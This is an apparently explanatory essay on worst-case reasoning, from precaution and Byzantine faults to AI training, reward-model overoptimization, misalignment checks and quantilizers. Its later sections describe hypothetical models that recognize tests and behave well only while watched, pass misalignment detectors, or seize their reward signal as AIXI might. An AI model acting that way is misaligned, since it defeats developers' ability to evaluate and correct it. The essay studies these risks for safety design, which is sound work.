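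The cost of safeguards adds up when there are many dangers. A planner who faces 1,000 separate dangers of this kind, each with a probability of one in a million, would pay 1,000 for all the safeguards. That is as much as one catastrophe would cost, but the safeguards avert a total expected loss of only 1.

Maximin can also be wasteful when the worst cases hardly differ. In Sniedovich's example, fully protecting a public facility from natural disasters costs 12 million dollars. A cheaper project costs 6 million and fails only in the worst of five scenarios, where 7 million in damage brings the total to 13 million. Minimax selects complete protection because its worst-case cost is 1 million lower. By expected cost, complete protection is better only if the worst scenario has a probability above 6/7. Rawls's third condition fails here, since anyone who can accept a cost of 12 million can presumably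 accept 13 million.

### Which dangers are realistic?

The precautionary principle in environmental law, which has appeared in international treaties since the 1980s, resembles maximin. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* summarizes it as requiring measures against any activity that can lead to a catastrophe for health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Taken literally, that requirement applies to almost every human activity.

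The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). It applies only to choices that meet Rawls's three conditions, and only to realistic outcomes. Gardiner thought climate change plausibly qualified. According to Hopster, everyone who works on the principle seems to agree that precaution requires a realistic threat.

This extra condition brings back a rough judgement of probability, because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic requires some view of how likely it is. How unlikely an outcome must be before it is dismissed should also depend on the stakes. If a safeguard costs $1 and prevents a loss of $1,000, the break-even probability is one in 1,000, so a danger known to have a probability below one in 100,000 is safe to ignore. If the loss is $1 million, the break-even probability falls to one in a million, and the same danger may well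 deserve attention.

*There is no core to precaution* argues against looking for a single rule. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation that can't be ranked as weaker or stronger forms of one principle, and claims that together they fit our intuitions better than Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle does. The warning against expecting too much from a formula is fair, but a navigator still has to decide how long a detour is worth making.

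### Safeguards with a catastrophe of their own

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because every option carries some risk. For example, long trials of a new medicine may prevent a disaster, but patients may die waiting for the medicine.

Maximin does give an answer in such cases, but the answer can depend on tiny differences between two huge losses. Suppose that the safeguard from the earlier example, which costs 1 and averts a loss of 1,000, can malfunction and cause a catastrophe itself:

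| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the danger | 10 percent | one in a million |
| Probability of a malfunction | one in a million | 10 percent |
| Loss from a malfunction | 1,000 | 998 |
| Worst loss without safeguard | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Worst loss with safeguard | 1,001 | 999 |
| Expected loss without safeguard | 100 | 0.001 |
| Expected loss with safeguard | 1.001 | 100.8 |

A decision-maker using maximin rejects the safeguard in case 1 and buys it in case 2, and both choices are terrible. They depend on whether a malfunction would cause a loss of 1,000 or 998, and nobody can estimate a catastrophe that precisely. Even a rough idea of which event is more likely would be a better guide.

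Sunstein defended a limited form of worst-case reasoning, an anti-catastrophe principle for the gravest risks when regulators cannot assign probabilities. He also wanted regulators to count the costs and dangers of the precautions.

### Faults and attackers

A probability estimated from past failures can become useless once someone starts causing failures on purpose. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* contrasts Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by accident as ordinary machines and programs do, with Satan's computer, a network controlled by an enemy who can alter any message at the most inconvenient moment.

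A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the magnetic strip of the card, but nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with someone else's, typed in his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money. He then taught other criminals the trick.

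Accidental damage would almost never turn one valid account number into another, so the flaw could have gone unnoticed through years of ordinary use. For any failure, a designer can ask whether it would become more common if everyone knew how to cause it, as this kind of fraud did and bad weather would not.

Error checks that work against random damage can fail against an attacker. A good 32-bit checksum, a short number calculated from a message to detect damage, misses random damage only about once in four billion times. But an attacker who changes the message can also replace the checksum with a newly calculated one and escape detection every time. To stop him, the check has to depend on a secret key.

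A long record without known attacks is also weak evidence of safety. Anderson and Needham report that one published protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, had a disastrous flaw that went unnoticed for twelve years. A flaw in another protocol, which Needham had helped to design, lasted seventeen years. An attacker could exploit it by relaying messages between two users.

### Mindless faults that look hostile

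Some accidents do the kind of damage one would expect from an enemy. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described a group of Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan, although some may be traitors who tell different colleagues different things. Engineers took the term "Byzantine fault" from this story. Driscoll's *Murphy Was an Optimist* defines it as a fault that presents different symptoms to different observers.

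His main example is from 13 May 2008. While a Space Shuttle was being fuelled, one of its four control computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer also disagreed, and during troubleshooting the remaining two disagreed with each other. All four computers were working properly. The fault was a cracked diode in a separate box that sent messages to all of them. The diode behaved like a capacitor, which left parts of each signal between the levels for 0 and 1. Whether a computer could read those parts depended on small differences in its receiver and wiring.

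Ordinary voting could not help, because it assumes that healthy computers have the same data. The remedy is for each computer to pass on what it received to the others and then take the majority. If a faulty box sends 1, 1 and 0 to three computers, each has 1, 1 and 0 after the exchange and settles on 1. If the box is healthy and sends 1 to all three, but one computer is faulty and passes on 0, the other two each have two 1s and settle on 1. Two computers are not enough, because one that received 1 from the box and 0 from its partner cannot determine whether the box or the partner is faulty.

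A similar problem occurred on 14 June 2020, when all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as it landed at Taipei. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) traces the shutdown to the Byzantine generals problem. The spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers failed to operate, according to *A real-world Byzantine failure* (2021), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, and the aircraft stopped about ten metres before the end of the runway. Driscoll complained in that discussion that the recommended fixes would make a repeat less likely but would not solve the underlying problem.

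Chance alone can produce such faults. NASA's *Test Stories* describes an experiment that exposed a communication chip to heavy ions from radioactive decay. Some of the resulting errors made the chip send messages slightly too early or too late. In many thousands of runs, Byzantine faults brought down the whole system several times. The radiation was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in service.

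If these faults are random, an engineer could in principle estimate their probability and ignore the rarest. Driscoll argues that experience cannot support such estimates. Critical systems must often fail less than once in 10 million or even 1 billion hours, but a designer midway through a career typically has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with the real system. A failure that happens once in 1,700 hours on average still has a 5 percent chance of never appearing in 5,000. A designer's feeling that a fault is "not credible" is therefore almost no evidence that it is rare enough to ignore.

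Designers who plan for arbitrary faults don't have to list them all, and the protection can slow a system only slightly. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a single method that covers both attacks and software errors. It needs four copies of a service to withstand the arbitrary failure of one, and a test file service built with it ran only 3 percent slower than an ordinary one. The guarantee does not cover correlated errors, such as a software bug that disables several copies together.

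### Drug resistance

Like Wiener's germ, bacteria respond to treatment without intending to. Suppose that one bacterium in 100 million happens to resist drug A, that one in 100 million happens to resist drug B, and that the two kinds of resistance arise independently. A patient carries a billion bacteria, so about ten of them resist A. If the doctor gives A alone, those ten survive and multiply. By the time they number a billion, about ten of them also resist B, and switching to B leads to the same failure. If she gives both drugs from the start, the chance that any bacterium survives is about one in ten million. (These numbers are invented, but the danger of resistance is a main reason why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once.)

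Drug A's first-year results therefore do not show how well it will work after wide use. But natural selection is a weaker opponent than a human attacker because it has no foresight. It favours bacteria that survive the current drug, whether or not their mutations would help against the next one. A doctor who assumed an opponent could choose any mutation would conclude that no drug is worth giving.

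A useful model of such a process has to specify which variants can arise, how quickly, and which of them survive. (Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent, the usual method of training AI models, is an opponent of this kind.)

### The height of a dike

Storms can be as dangerous as an enemy, but they do not target the lowest dike. After a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the Dutch government appointed a committee to plan better defences. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), the mathematician David van Dantzig chose the height of a dike by minimizing expected cost.

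In a simple version of his calculation, raising the dike by X metres costs kX and a flood causes a loss of V. The yearly probability of a flood is p₀ at the present height and falls exponentially as the dike gets higher, at a rate α. With a discount rate of δ, the expected total cost is

kX + Vp₀ exp(−αX)/δ

where the second term is the present value of all future flood losses. The cost is lowest when one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it saves, which gives

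X = (1/α) × ln(αVp₀/(δk))

For example, let each metre cost 40 and reduce the probability of a flood tenfold, and let a flood cause a loss of 20,000. The present yearly probability is 0.4 percent and the discount rate is 2 percent:

| Extra height in metres | Building cost | Expected flood losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1 | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| 2.36 | 94 | 17 | 112 |
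| 3 | 120 | 4 | 124 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.4 | 160 |

At the best height, the yearly probability of a flood is about one in 58,000. No tidal record is long enough to confirm such a figure, so the calculation relies heavily on the exponential curve. The answer is not very sensitive to errors, however. If the probability of a flood is really ten times higher than the planner thinks, the best dike is one metre higher, and her mistake costs about 116. If it is ten times lower, she has built one metre too high and wasted about 24. A planner who is equally worried about both errors should therefore build somewhat higher than the formula says, even if she does not assume the worst.

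Minimax gives the planner no useful answer here, because the answer depends entirely on which storms she considers possible. If a large enough storm can overtop any dike, the worst cost is always 20,000 plus the price of the dike, so the minimax choice is to build nothing. If she decides that the water can never rise more than 5 metres above the present dike, the minimax choice is to add exactly 5 metres, at a cost of 200.

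### Assuming the worst as a research method

Cryptographers usually assume a powerful attacker, even for users whom nobody is likely to attack. They often cannot know who will use a protocol, and one written for messages between friends may later carry payments. They also have trouble predicting attacks. Anderson and Needham point out that a designer can check a protocol for familiar mistakes, but that someone occasionally finds a new one. If a proof covers every attack within stated limits, the designer does not have to guess which of those attacks will come next. When no proof is possible, a single attack worked out on paper can show why before anyone builds the system.

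Guarding against the worst case often takes little extra work. Adding the users' names to the messages repairs the protocol that Needham helped design. Anderson and Needham recommend explicitly including the sender, recipient and time in messages, and they suggest that imagining a "thoroughly wicked" computer could also help people who design for ordinary faults. A message that includes a name and a time does less harm if it arrives late or at the wrong machine.

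Using a longer key also adds very little to the defender's work. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than ten trillion years to try them all, and each further bit doubles that time.

Most other fields must give up more to protect against the worst case, and many problems have no solution if the opponent is unrestricted. This is largely true even of cryptography. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that perfect secrecy requires a secret key at least as long as the message. Cryptographers therefore assume that the attacker has limited computing power, and rely on mathematical problems that they believe, but have not proved, to be hard. Similarly, the exchange of messages that protects against a Byzantine fault cannot guarantee agreement if a third or more of the participants are faulty, unless participants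 can sign their messages.

Sniedovich notes that if every available act breaks some requirement in at least one state, the maximin problem has no solution. One alternative he describes is to choose the act that meets the requirements in the largest share of states, so an act that works in 80 percent of them beats one that works in 25 percent. This always gives an answer, but it counts all states equally, as Laplace's rule does, so the answer depends on how finely the possibilities are divided into states.

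A proof that nothing works can still be useful if the researcher then asks which of the opponent's powers she has to remove. An engineer who learns that one faulty unit can defeat a system of three units, but not a system of four, knows to buy a fourth. The method wastes effort if she keeps trying to protect against powers that no real opponent has, or that would let him win some other way. Anderson and Needham concede that their strictest login protocol might be "overkill" in some applications, since an attacker who can manipulate the network could wait until the user has logged in and then take over the session.

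A designer who assumes a very strong opponent can still overlook what real ones do. Anderson (1993), in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, surveyed fraud against retail banks and found that technical attacks such as code-breaking caused only a minority of it. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which most security failures came from blunders in design and management. For instance, the designers of one prepaid electricity meter protected the amount of money recorded on each token but not the tariff, so customers could run their meters almost forever on tokens that set the price at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour.

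## Whether a training process acts like an opponent

An AI model in training keeps changing while its developers test it and set limits on it, much as bacteria change when exposed to a drug. Some of those changes could make the tests ineffective. Whether developers should plan for an opponent depends on what drives the changes.

### What gradient descent responds to

Most current AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. To train one, a computer runs the model on some examples and calculates a loss. It then works out the slope of the loss for each parameter, meaning how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and moves every parameter a small step downhill:

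new value = old value − step size × slope

If the developers use a score that should be high instead of a loss that should be low, the computer adds the last term.

Suppose people rate a model's answers, and two of the model's parameters, a and b, matter. Raising a makes the answers more accurate, and raising b makes them more flattering. The raters' average score is a + 3b, but the real value of the answers is a − b. The score has a slope of 1 in a and 3 in b, so with a step size of 0.1 the computer raises a by 0.1 and b by 0.3. The score rises by 1 and the real value falls by 0.2.

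The calculation does not use the real value, so this is not sabotage, though it looks like it. If flattery had no effect on the raters, the slope for b would be zero and b would not change. An enemy would still raise b, because flattery makes the answers worse.

Gradient descent can reach any parameter setting that a path of small improvements leads to. It uses only the slopes, and it is affected by a safeguard only if the safeguard's result changes the score.

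### Four positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people who build advanced AI need the habits of computer security. He explains them in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a computer that tried a billion random inputs every second would not find one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might find one quickly. Yudkowsky adds that the attacker's search matters more than the hostility, because any process that selects strongly for unusual states can lead a program into states its designer never considered.

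Yudkowsky's remedy is to remove assumptions instead of blocking attacks one at a time. A programmer who fears that thieves will read a password file could encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere, but a thief who can read the file can probably read the key too. It is better to store only a one-way hash, a number calculated from each password that does not reveal the password, so that the design still works if someone reads the file. He applied the same reasoning when someone told him that an AI system was unlikely to improve very fast overnight. He answered that nobody should have to guess the speed, because the system could measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer approved.

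In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky grants that an AI system is not an adversary if everything goes right, but he still wants the same rigour as if it were one. His example is NASA, which is this rigorous without facing an intelligent enemy. By its standards, a space probe's software must not crash even when seven planets line up.

Scott Garrabrant, who also worked at MIRI, makes the point about search mathematically in *Optimization Amplifies*. A number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about 0.003 percent of the time. (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006 percent also counts numbers below −4.) The largest of 100,000 such numbers exceeds 4 about 96 percent of the time.

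Strong selection also magnifies small errors in the target. Suppose someone draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, the one kept is above 0.5 in 51 percent of cases. With 10,000, it is almost certain to be close to 1. Changing the target to 0.501 lowers the 51 percent to 49 percent when ten numbers are drawn, but with 10,000 it makes the one kept almost certain to be close to 0.

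Garrabrant therefore distrusts arguments that something is too rare to matter. His example is the number 82,000, which contains only the digits 0 and 1 in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. Probability arguments and a search up to 2,000 digits suggest that no number above 1 does this in bases 2 to 6, but nobody has proved it. He would accept that kind of evidence when planning for an asteroid or a plague, but not for a system under strong optimization.

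The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separates two reasons for expecting the worst: something may be working against you, or most of the available options may happen to be bad. The first applies when a hostile AI system proposes plans and ten clever people check them for traps. Shlegeris agrees with Yudkowsky that the system will probably find a trap they miss. He puts training in the second category because gradient descent isn't working against anyone. He therefore thinks it matters how common bad models are, and matters very little whether there exists a bad model that could get through training.

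Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, argues more optimistically that a training method that produces a good model 99 percent of the time will go on doing so, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat it. Attackers do adapt, so a computer defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks soon blocks almost none. Pope also doubts that intuitions from security carry over to machine learning, since swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model does little harm, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it.

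Garrabrant and Pope can both be right, because selection amplifies only what affects the score. The tallest of 100,000 people is extremely tall but probably has ordinary eyesight. Strong training makes an error common if the error raises the score, as flattery did, but can leave an unrelated error as rare as before. Pope's 99 percent should therefore hold as long as developers repeat the same kind of training, but it may not hold if they optimize much harder and produce errors that never appeared in shorter runs.

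### Retraining until a model passes

An invented example shows what follows from Shlegeris's distinction. A model is bad if it would act against its developers' intentions once in use. A check passes every good model and 1 percent of bad ones. The developers train one model after another from scratch and use the first that passes the check.

If b is the share of bad models among the candidates, Bayes' rule gives their share among the accepted models as

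0.01b / (0.01b + 1 − b)

| Bad candidates | Bad among accepted | Average number of models trained |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 2 |
| 90% | 8% | 9 |
| 99% | 50% | 50 |
| 99.9% | 91% | 91 |

An attacker who could pick any of the candidates would be much more likely to get a bad model accepted. With 500 bad models to choose from, he would have a 99 percent chance of finding one that passes. The developers don't select for bad models. The model they accept is a random draw from those that pass, however many failed before it.

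The check is still almost useless in the last row, where it could pass only about one bad model in 100,000 if bad models are to make up just 1 percent of those accepted. Yudkowsky's fear that good models are a narrow target therefore doesn't depend on the training process being hostile. Pope answers that training does not draw evenly from all possible models. Developers use similar methods and similar human text, so he expects the resulting models to resemble one another, and people, more than the number of possible models suggests. Nobody has measured the base rate, b, for advanced systems, so the disagreement about it matters more here than any disagreement about hostility.

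Developers who don't know b can learn about it from the failures. Suppose they think b is equally likely to be 50 percent or 99.9 percent. If the first model passes, the probability that it is bad is about 3 percent. That probability rises to 38 percent if five models fail before one passes, and to 91 percent if twenty do. A long series of failures suggests that the developers' ideas share a flaw, so they should put less trust in the model that finally passes.

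### When the verdict enters the score

The numbers in the table are for a check that isn't used in training. The developers could instead add a penalty to the loss whenever a model fails, so that they wouldn't have to train 91 models. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott explains why this can ruin the check. In his example, 10 percent of candidates are good, and the check passes 90 percent of good models and fails 90 percent of bad ones. If the developers apply it only at the end and retrain after each failure, half of the accepted models are good. If they train on it, he expects only about 10 percent to be good, the same as with no check.

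His argument assumes that for every bad model that fails the check, another bad model with almost the same parameters passes. Training can then remove the penalty in a few small steps, and nothing in the score favours the much longer path to a good model.

MacDermott also gives a version of the story with people. Alice wants to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, so she asks strangers to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence. The first person to pass his poster looks up the translation and collects the money, whether or not they speak French.

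The assumption about distance may be wrong, since becoming good is sometimes the easiest way to pass. In the earlier example, call it a repair when training turns a bad model that failed into a good one. The shares of bad models at the end are then:

| Bad candidates | Check kept out of training | Check in the score, no repairs | Check in the score, half repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50% | 25% |
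| 90% | 8% | 90% | 45% |
| 99% | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 99.9% | 50% |

Keeping the check out of training works much better when good models are fairly common. When they are very rare, retraining mostly produces bad models that the check misses, and training on the check is better if that repairs more than about 9 percent of the failures. But every model passes after such training, so the developers can't use the check to tell which case they are in.

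A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, is about a similar trade-off. Ordinary training scores already contain many imperfect signs of good behaviour, and the reply recommends using some in training and holding others in reserve. How well developers can still measure the result depends on which signs they hold back. A reserve check helps only if it catches models that fool the checks used in training. Training against a monitor of a model's behaviour or reasoning can make the monitor less informative, although *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on imperfect signs of good behaviour can also help produce that behaviour.

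Developers can also let the check's verdict influence training through their own choices. When they retrain, they usually look at which ideas did best on the check, try similar ones, and keep the model with the highest result. The check then guides a search even though no gradient passes through it, and its results become unreliable, just as a plan's past totals do once a planner has used them to choose it. MacDermott acknowledges this, but points out that in ordinary machine learning it causes much less trouble than training on the check directly.

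### Optimizing against a reward model

One common training method deliberately uses an imperfect judge, called a reward model, to score answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. The developers then optimize the answers of the main model, called the policy, for a high score. They can use reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters, or best-of-n sampling, which takes n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

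Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true quality of the answers. Human judgments were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Its "gold" scores counted as the truth, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its choices. Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the policy by the relative entropy between the new policy and the original one. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

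best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. Under the first, the best distance is α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Under the second, it takes about 2.7 times the best distance to lose the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

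Larger proxies and more data improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original policy. Penalizing that distance worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

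Random errors in the proxy explain only part of this. If the proxy score is the true value plus independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero, then

expected true value = proxy score × variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

With equal variances, the true value rises half as much as the proxy score, so it never falls as the score increases. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors have some other distribution or something else is going wrong.

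Rare, large errors would be enough. Suppose that the proxy ranks ordinary answers perfectly, and that their true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One answer in 1,000 has a true value of −3, but a fault in the proxy gives it the highest score of all:

| Answers sampled | Chance of choosing a faulty answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
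| 10 | 1% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.70 |

This is Garrabrant's effect, and it occurs here without any hostility. An opponent who could move the policy equally far would lower the true value from the start. The early rise in true value in Gao's curves is good evidence that optimization against a reward model is not a search for the worst outcome, though the later fall shows how it can still produce a bad one.

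*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred the new answers. These methods tend to favour long answers, but correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

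Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model. Possible answers have independent, normally distributed true values with standard deviation σ, a fraction p of them suit any given question, and the developers have M comparisons. If the relative entropy from the original policy is at most K, then

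average gain in true value ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The limit from K comes from the inequality that governs Hansen and Sargent's opponent, who distorts a probability model at a price θ. Here it gives

gain ≤ θK + σ²/(2θ)

for every positive θ, and the right-hand side is smallest at σ√(2K). The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they reveal nothing about the others. The highest of N normal values is on average no more than σ√(2 log N), so extra data helps very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37 percent.

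Once K exceeds the second limit, further optimization cannot raise the guaranteed ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies increasing K by about 2.3. In best-of-n sampling, where K is roughly log n − 1, this increase corresponds to sampling about ten times as many answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M, which the rule predicts, explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score. Log M explained 99.0 percent, which is practically the same. For the larger proxies with error-free labels, the square root fitted significantly better. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted badly throughout. When random errors changed a third of the labels, the fits were somewhat looser. The experiments selected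 or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, so they did not test gradient descent on the policy. A gold model may also share errors with its proxies that people would not make.

(Some proposed remedies limit the search by choosing at random among fairly good options, or combine several reward models.)

### The trained model as an opponent

Gradient descent has no aims, but it may produce a model that does. Shlegeris and Pope both accept that a model whose aims conflict with its developers' would be an opponent. Such a model could adapt, for example by recognizing a test and behaving well until it was over.

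In the retraining example, suppose that half of the candidates are bad, and that one bad model in ten recognizes the check and always passes it. The pass rate of bad models then rises from 1 percent to 10.9 percent, and the share of accepted models that are bad rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. More than nine in ten of the bad models that pass are now ones that recognize the check, because retraining has removed nearly all the others. If every bad model recognizes the check, half of the accepted models are bad. The developers protected the check from the training process by keeping it out of the score throughout, but a trained model could still recognize the check and pass it.

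The four positions differ on how likely training is to produce such a model. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes a reward signal. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who defined AIXI, imagined that its makers would control the signal and use it to train the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal. Yudkowsky stresses that this would not be a malfunction, since maximizing reward is AIXI's only goal.

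Pope replies that a process can select for something without producing a model with that goal. Water settles where its gravitational energy is lowest, but it doesn't dig lake beds to sink further. Training shapes language models to predict text, yet a model told that it can influence its future training data does not simply choose the most predictable text. The models he discussed were 2023 chatbots, which had few chances to act on the world.

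Yudkowsky does not want developers to rely on defeating such an opponent. Under Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, they should never run a computation that searches for ways to hurt them. If their main way of keeping an AI system off the internet is to unplug the cable, they are relying on the system to fail in its search for another way online. A system that does not search for one would be safer.

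Pope has the same goal but thinks it is easier to reach. He argues that no one can withstand every kind of pressure, and that torture or starvation could make almost anyone behave badly. Decent people stay decent partly because they avoid such situations, and he expects developers can train AI systems to avoid inputs that would corrupt them. Such training would help protect a system from outside manipulation, but only if the system's aims were good to begin with.

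The training process is also hard to separate from the model it produces, because training has to run the model to score it. Shlegeris's reassurance about rare bad models applies only to models that training never produces. Once a model with conflicting aims is running, it could recognize that it is in training and earn high scores by behaving well there. Gradient descent would then do little or nothing to change those aims, and the high scores would show only how the model behaves when it believes it is in training.

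## AI safeguards designed for the worst case

A developer who cannot tell whether a model is behaving well or only appears to be can still limit the harm its errors do. Several proposed safeguards do this by assuming an enemy with a specific power. In one design the enemy decides which actions do hidden harm, and in others it decides which of several judges to believe or which theory of the world is true. Each guarantee holds only while the real errors are ones that the assumed enemy could cause.

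### Quantilizers

An AI system that maximizes a score may choose an action that scores well only because the score leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and has no incentive to avoid causing a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the institute, proposed a milder rule than maximizing, which she called a quantilizer.

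A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one of those at random. If q is 0.01, it draws from the top 1 percent.

Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which the score ignores and which is never negative. Discarding everything outside the top fraction makes the remaining actions 1/q times as probable as before. The quantilizer's probability P(a) therefore satisfies

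P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

for every action. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected hidden cost ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost under the trusted distribution

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This holds for every cost function, including one that an enemy picks after studying the score and q. If the trusted distribution has an expected hidden cost of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 0.1.

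No other rule with the same cost guarantee as a quantilizer achieves a higher expected score. Suppose a designer insists that the expected cost never exceed 1/q times the trusted level, whatever the cost function. The enemy can put the entire cost on one action a and make all the others free. The expected cost is then P(a)/γ(a) times the trusted level, where P(a) is the probability that the designer's rule picks a and γ(a) is the probability that a trusted person would. She therefore has to keep P(a) at or below γ(a)/q for every action. She gets the highest expected score by giving the best action the most probability allowed, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. A maximizer puts all its probability on a single action, so if a trusted person would take that action once in a million times, the enemy can raise the expected cost to a million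 times the trusted level.

The designer still has to choose q. Suppose that scores under the trusted distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that hidden costs use the same units and average 0.001. The top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the result after hidden costs is at least 1 − q/2 − 0.001/q:

| q | Average score | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
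| 1 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.010 | 0.940 |
| 0.045 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.895 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1.000 | −0.0005 |

The best value of q is about 0.045. Lowering it further barely improves the score and lets the enemy do much more harm. A q of 1 imitates the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* notes that imitation is best when the score hardly differs between actions, since departing from trusted behaviour then risks a loss for little gain.

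Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An answer can be selected only if it is among the n answers drawn, so its probability of being chosen rises at most n-fold. In the earlier example with one faulty answer in 1,000, best-of-100 sampling selected a faulty answer about 10 percent of the time, almost the most the bound allows.

The usual penalty on relative entropy protects less well against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A relative entropy of 0.05 was enough to make a one-in-a-million event more than 6,000 times as likely. A quantilizer with the same relative entropy from its trusted distribution has a q of about 0.95 and can make that event at most 5 percent more likely.

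### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The factor 1/q applies to a single decision, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 makes ten decisions, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as probable. For example, if a trusted programmer would write a certain destructive ten-line program once in 10¹² attempts, this quantilizer, writing one line at a time, could write it once in 100 attempts.

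If each line did harm separately, the total would stay within ten times the trusted level, but here the harm comes only from the lines in combination. Developers can restore that limit by drawing whole programs from the trusted distribution and picking one from the top tenth. They then get a program about as good as the programmer's better efforts, rather than one with ten carefully selected lines.

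A bad trusted distribution causes trouble even in a single decision. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. If one apple in 100 is rotten and the rotten ones score highest, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 picks a rotten apple every time. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions would come from. Developers need a lot of evidence to show that a distribution is good enough, because a rare kind of harm may never appear in the record.

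A quantilizer can do harm even when the human actions it chooses from are harmless on average. Suppose that half of a person's actions have an unseen benefit of 1,000 and the other half an unseen harm of 1,000, so the unseen effects average zero. A quantilizer with a q of 0.5 might keep only the harmful half and lose 1,000 every time. *When to use quantilization* concludes that only imitation has a guarantee in such cases. Quantilizing suits tasks in which unseen effects can make an action much worse than its score suggests but not much better, and in which everything that matters to people is reflected in either the score or their own behaviour.

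*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect limited optimization of this kind to be cost-effective, because it restricts all of a system's planning. The cap on probabilities limits rare brilliant actions as much as rare disastrous ones. If a trusted mathematician would find a certain proof once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000. The loss in the table was small because good actions were common there. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to ordinary work, which they can do somewhat better than people, than to making discoveries.

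### Reward ensembles

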